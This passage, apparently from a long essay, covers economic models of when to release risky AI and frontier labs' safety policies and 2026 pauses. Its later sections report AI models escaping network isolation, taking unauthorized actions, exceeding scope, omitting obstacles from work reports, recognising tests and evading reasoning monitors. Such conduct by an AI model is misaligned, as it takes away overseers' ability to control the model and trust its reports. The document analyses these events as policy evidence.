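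Transition risk, by contrast, comes from making each advance. If that risk is the same whenever the advance happens, going faster or slower doesn't change the total. Stopping altogether avoids the risk of every advance not yet made, but a delay helps only if people use it to make the next advance safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that growth can make people safer. As in Jones's model, richer people value survival more relative to consumption, so a good government spends more on safety. The hazard may then rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last.

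Their result for state risk holds only if all technology speeds up together, including whatever makes people safer. In their counterexample, the hazard at time t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)^2, a factor that falls as safety improves over time, regardless of what happens to technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2, and civilisation has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster than 1 + t, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. People who want to slow AI usually think their situation is like this, because safety research and laws cannot be sped up as much as AI can.

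When both kinds of risk are present, the best time to act depends on how fast each changes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits Binder (2021) with the rule of waiting until further delay would add no more to the chance of a safe transition than the background risk would take away. Suppose an advance carries a 10 percent risk that halves every year. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is about six years, and by then the advance carries a risk of 0.14 percent. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the best delay is less than three years, and the remaining risk is ten times as high.

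Slowing down can even increase the total danger if safety research is unproductive. Gan tested this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* with a monthly cap on hazard that limits how fast development can go. When safety research is unproductive, the cap slows development so much that the lower monthly hazard, added up over more months, can exceed the total hazard of going at full speed.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

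Bostrom uses the same trade-off to ask when people should launch *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left to live on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk x that everyone dies satisfies

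(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. He therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, not to Russian roulette.

This does not mean that people should launch at a 96 percent risk if waiting could lower it. The table applies his assumptions to a launch whose risk starts at 50 percent, without discounting later years of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
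|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.0 percent |

The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, people die while waiting for very little, and if it improves quickly, a short wait provides most of the benefit.

Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. His models therefore often favor developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use. He adds safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

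The best time to launch depends largely on whose interests count. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy ones. Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, though he argued in an earlier paper that very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. The case for launching early would also weaken if ordinary medicine made people live much longer. If deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would do people about as much harm as waiting less than ten does now.

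He warns that an actual pause may go badly. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or drive the work into secret military programmes. If computer hardware keeps improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. These are possibilities rather than estimates, but they mean the best delay in a model may not be available in practice.

### When a rival may release first

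All these calculations assume that the product will still be worth releasing after the wait, but a rival can gain the benefits first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this threat can lead two rational competitors to deploy a dangerous AI even if both expect to lose by it.

Let π be the chance that deployment goes well, V the prize, S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second, D the harm that each competitor suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deploying. The first to deploy expects

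(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the second expects

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

Each prefers to be first if the first amount is larger. The harm D appears in both amounts, so it cancels out, and a worse catastrophe does not discourage them from being first.

Suppose two firms could each make the example release, the first to release gets the whole $20 million, and each firm counts all $5,000 million of harm as its own loss. Releasing first is then worth −$30.2 million to a firm, and letting its rival release is worth −$50 million. Each firm therefore releases, although both would be better off if neither did.

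The harm cancels only because each firm assumes that its rival will release if it does not. If the rival might also hold back, waiting might prevent the catastrophe. In this example, a firm should wait if it thinks the rival is less than about 60 percent likely to release, and that threshold rises with the harm. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. He cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on whether to start racing, in which mutual restraint can last if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first.

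Firms race harder to release first when they fear that a rival is careless. If a firm thinks its rival's release would have a 2 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 1 percent, its expected loss from letting the rival go first rises from $50 million to $100 million. If each firm thinks it is the safer one, those most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to release first.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for each company to post money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without a safety certificate. In the model, the liability would have to be twice D to remove the problem entirely. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, but a smaller amount would still help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. If deploying costs nothing, as in the example, the second firm would need half of it. Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would stop the race, because the prize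 would still be there, but it could if it convinced each side that the other would now wait.

### Racing on release dates

Two firms can release too early even if neither fears a catastrophe. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two firms developing AI systems that become better and safer with time. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. Harm to the public does not reduce the firms' profits, so even a firm with no rival releases earlier than is best for society.

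A rival brings the release date forward much further. In Qi's worked example, a system's quality after t months is 1 − e^(−γt). Suppose γ is 0.1 and firms discount profits by 1 percent a month. A firm with no rival would release after 24 months, at 91 percent of the highest possible quality. If the first of two firms to release gets 70 percent of the market, being first becomes worthwhile after 3.8 months, at 32 percent quality. If the first firm gets 60 percent, it becomes worthwhile after about 7 months. With no advantage in being first, both firms would wait the full 24 months.

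Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can correct the timing, but that a compulsory waiting period makes things worse. If every firm must wait two months between announcing a finished system and releasing it, the firms in this example announce two months earlier. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, as when a drug company submits a drug for approval, so the public gets the system on the same date but at a lower quality of 17 percent. If the firm could keep improving the system during the wait, or if a regulator could reject it, the waiting period would not necessarily make things worse.

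### Prizes and shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that fear a catastrophe but still race for a prize, as real companies may. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hope to gain. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, an 18-month race with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, if the companies followed the common rule that was best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

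Companies race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because going faster improves its odds of winning the prize. To separate these reasons, Gan calculates that one more month of delay at racing speed would lower the total hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger explain why a company would refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by up to 0.0075, and in the model, the prize accounts for the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the shared danger first leaves a smaller part of the gap due to the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

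These shares depend on how Gan measures the pull of the prize. He assumes that the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the pull strong enough to explain that choice. If they go fast because they think the danger is small, he wrongly attributes their speed to competition. The common rule helps only because safety research continues during the delay. If nobody learned anything about safety, and the danger came from using powerful models rather than from building stronger ones, slowing down would increase the risk.

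One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings on capabilities immediately, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that companies actually publish late and incompletely, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The audits could lead companies to do more safety work. Even if every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed share, racing would still carry a 53.6 percent risk.

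## How AI developers decide on releases

AI companies still decide mostly for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic published the first set of rules for these decisions in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025. The rules resemble a ruin limit, because a company has to make a dangerous model safe enough before it may profit from releasing it. But they mostly use words such as "acceptable" where a ruin limit would set a maximum probability.

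### Thresholds without probabilities

METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared the twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could enable severe harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make and use a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company has to guard it more closely against theft and add safeguards against misuse. Nine policies give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

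The thresholds that METR quotes describe what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. Google DeepMind comes closest to an expected-value rule, since one of its thresholds refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale", but the definition contains no figure. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical benchmarks than the others do, but benchmark scores don't measure the probability of catastrophe.

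Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance.

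These scores measure companies' written commitments, and their actual practice may be better or worse. The benchmark also comes from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and some of the same people worked on both. But the vague wording is a problem even if the scoring is flawed. If the firm in the example had promised to reduce its risk to an "acceptable" level, it could defend a release after four months of safety work, after two, or today.

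In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework covers foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. These thresholds define how severe an accident must be to count, but they don't limit the acceptable probability of one.

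California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of being fined by promising less or by making its promises vaguer.

### Anthropic's rule and its rivals

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after METR's comparison. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 requires it to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic has such an argument or has used up its lead. Without a significant lead, the policy does not require a pause.

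Suppose the firm in the example followed this rule and delayed only as long as it had to. Four months of safety work would be best for everyone, and the release would then be worth $4.9 million, counting all harm. With a two-month lead, the firm would release at a risk of 0.25 percent, and the release would be worth $1.5 million. With a one-month lead, it would release at a risk of 0.5 percent, for an expected loss of $8.1 million.

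The argument for the rule is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. This argument is good if the danger comes once, from whichever company gets there first. It is weaker if each company's release carries a separate risk, because a rival's release then does not make a second one safer. Another release with a 1 percent risk of the example's accident would still add $50 million of expected harm.

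Under the growth-rate criterion, a rich firm and a poor one can reach different decisions about the same product. Under Version 3.0, a leading developer and one that is behind can likewise reach different decisions about the same model with the same evidence of danger, although the public faces the same risk from both.

Anthropic must also judge how large its lead is. In November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index that combines many benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's best model at 62 and Google's at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). People at the company could reasonably disagree about whether three points is a significant lead.

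### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two main levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

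At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

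In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described how it now applies these ideas from training onwards. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed test environments with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring, because the model's behaviour is least certain |
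| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More reliance on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the system |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The same, for a much larger group of users |

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Starting the reviews before release makes sense, since a model can do harm while a company is still training it. But OpenAI gives no probability threshold for passing or failing a model, and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

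The company also wants to support them with *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For an AI model, Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments:

- the model lacks the dangerous ability;
- controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability;
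- the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

A safety case can support a numerical claim, such as a risk below 0.1 percent, or the vaguer claim that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

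### The summer pauses

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in 2026 give some idea of how such rules work in practice. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based this conclusion on preliminary internal tests and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted cautiously, before it knew whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

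That month the company also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so because of the Astra results and a July security breach by other OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research. New monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

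Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This resembles a ruin limit, but OpenAI set a list of security measures and did not estimate how much risk they removed or how much remained.

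Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Criteria of this kind make it harder to end a pause just because it has become expensive. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's criteria to know how strict they were.

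### Releasing one Astra and withholding the next

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had a Critical rating in cybersecurity, on 3 September. In tests without the usual safeguards, the model had turned every known software flaw in one benchmark into a working attack and found two previously unknown flaws, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express. OpenAI therefore made the public version refuse advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack, but let approved participants in its cyber-defence programme use more of the model's abilities.

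OpenAI gave up some revenue and usefulness to make GPT-6 Astra safer. It did not publish estimates of how likely someone was to get past the model's refusals or how much harm that would cause. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. The review offers some outside reassurance, but this account of it comes from OpenAI.

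OpenAI also released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. It runs the model on computers it controls, so it can still withdraw access. But the second stage began only days after the first, which was too little time to reveal misuse that takes months to plan.

In late September OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI cited internal evaluation but did not give a failure rate or say what rate would have been low enough for release.

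Holding the model back meant a delay of about seven weeks before the next Astra. Mynavi News reports that in that time Anthropic overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google released a cheaper model that scored higher on the combined index. This is the clearest case of a company accepting a commercial loss for safety, but OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product.

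IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an actual containment failure, in which a research model got around its network isolation on 20 September. OpenAI resumed with the models cut off from the internet, and built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI has not estimated how likely another failure is.

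### The November release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the Critical rating in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, rated a model High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, focuses on better professional work and on prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra.

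In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes mixed results from OpenAI's own safety report. On most tests of whether it behaves as intended, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also less resistant to attempts to get around its refusals, and OpenAI adjusted the refusals in response.

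These results weaken all three of the usual arguments in a safety case. The Critical rating means OpenAI cannot argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The model's ability to evade monitors weakens the argument that controls will contain it, and its ability to recognise tests makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring. None of this proves that the release was a mistake. thezvi, who is very critical, thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now, if they see both the model's reasoning and its actions.

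The finding about omitted obstacles is harder to reconcile with the September decision. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, and then released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related test. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had become more willing to release.

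OpenAI also judges each model separately and keeps no running total of risk, as it would under a safety budget. It released two Critical-rated flagships within 11 weeks. If each such release carried a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe and the company kept up that pace, the combined risk would be about 0.5 percent a year.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and was moving over 100 more employees to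 safety projects.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models while smaller research projects continued. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

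An expected-value calculation would need the cost of the delay, the harm from a catastrophe and how much the delay would lower the probability of one. For example, if waiting cost $1 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, a delay that lowered the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points would be worthwhile. The reports of Anthropic's decision contain none of these numbers. The 18,000 fixed issues are evidence of work done, but they do not show how many serious ones remain.

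Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Its best model led the combined index, and its stock market listing on 19 November had raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay therefore shows that the company will give up some of a lead, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do without one.

### Judgement or fixed numbers

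The developers' best argument for judgement is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research could take decades to reach the standard of mature industries. Meanwhile, he says, companies should adopt rough commitments and revise them as problems appear, much as they release early versions of a product. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous a commitment is and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. Practices that companies have already tried can also make later regulation easier to write.

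Amodei (2026) gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects comparing AI to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk by how they build and test their models. He is right that they can, but this is no objection to a numerical limit, because a limit gives developers a reason to lower the risk.

Critics reply that when a rule leaves room for judgement, developers yield to commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether developers were learning or backsliding.

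Anthropic's history supports both readings. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level before it had fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision changed how the levels worked. Karnofsky's approach allows such revisions, but a company could also make them because an old promise had become inconvenient. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* takes the second view, and notes that Anthropic gave up what the author considers its last binding commitment while it was growing fast and preparing to go public.

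In 2026, OpenAI withheld a finished model and both companies stopped valuable training. These events do not support the strongest version of this criticism, that companies always put profit first. But the companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and their longest announced pauses lasted weeks. With a fixed numerical limit on risk, someone would still have to use judgement to estimate the risk, but outsiders could see whether a company had changed its estimate or its standard, which they usually can't see under the present rules.

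### Proposals for common limits

Both companies now argue that firms should not have to slow down alone. In September OpenAI called for international standards, with shared definitions of good evidence and minimum technical safeguards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it also opposed fully autonomous *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, unless it can be done safely.

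In the same month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases if they found the risk unacceptable.

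The most concrete limit is a waiting period before a company uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei suggests that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. If safety work reduced risk as quickly as it does for the firm in the example, waiting 90 days would cut a 1 percent risk to about 0.125 percent, while waiting 14 days would cut it to about 0.7 percent.

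Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of the proposed law but sees no explanation of why Amodei believes they can, or of how Anthropic would find out in time if it was wrong. He also doubts that mandatory tests will have much effect unless the law specifies who judges the results, and reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

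A law that applied to all developers would remove one reason for Anthropic's rule about rivals, since a company that waited would no longer fall behind competitors bound by the same law. A regulator, rather than the company, would decide what risk is acceptable. The regulator would still need a standard for "unacceptable", and could face the same pressure to adjust that standard whenever a popular model was about to fail it.
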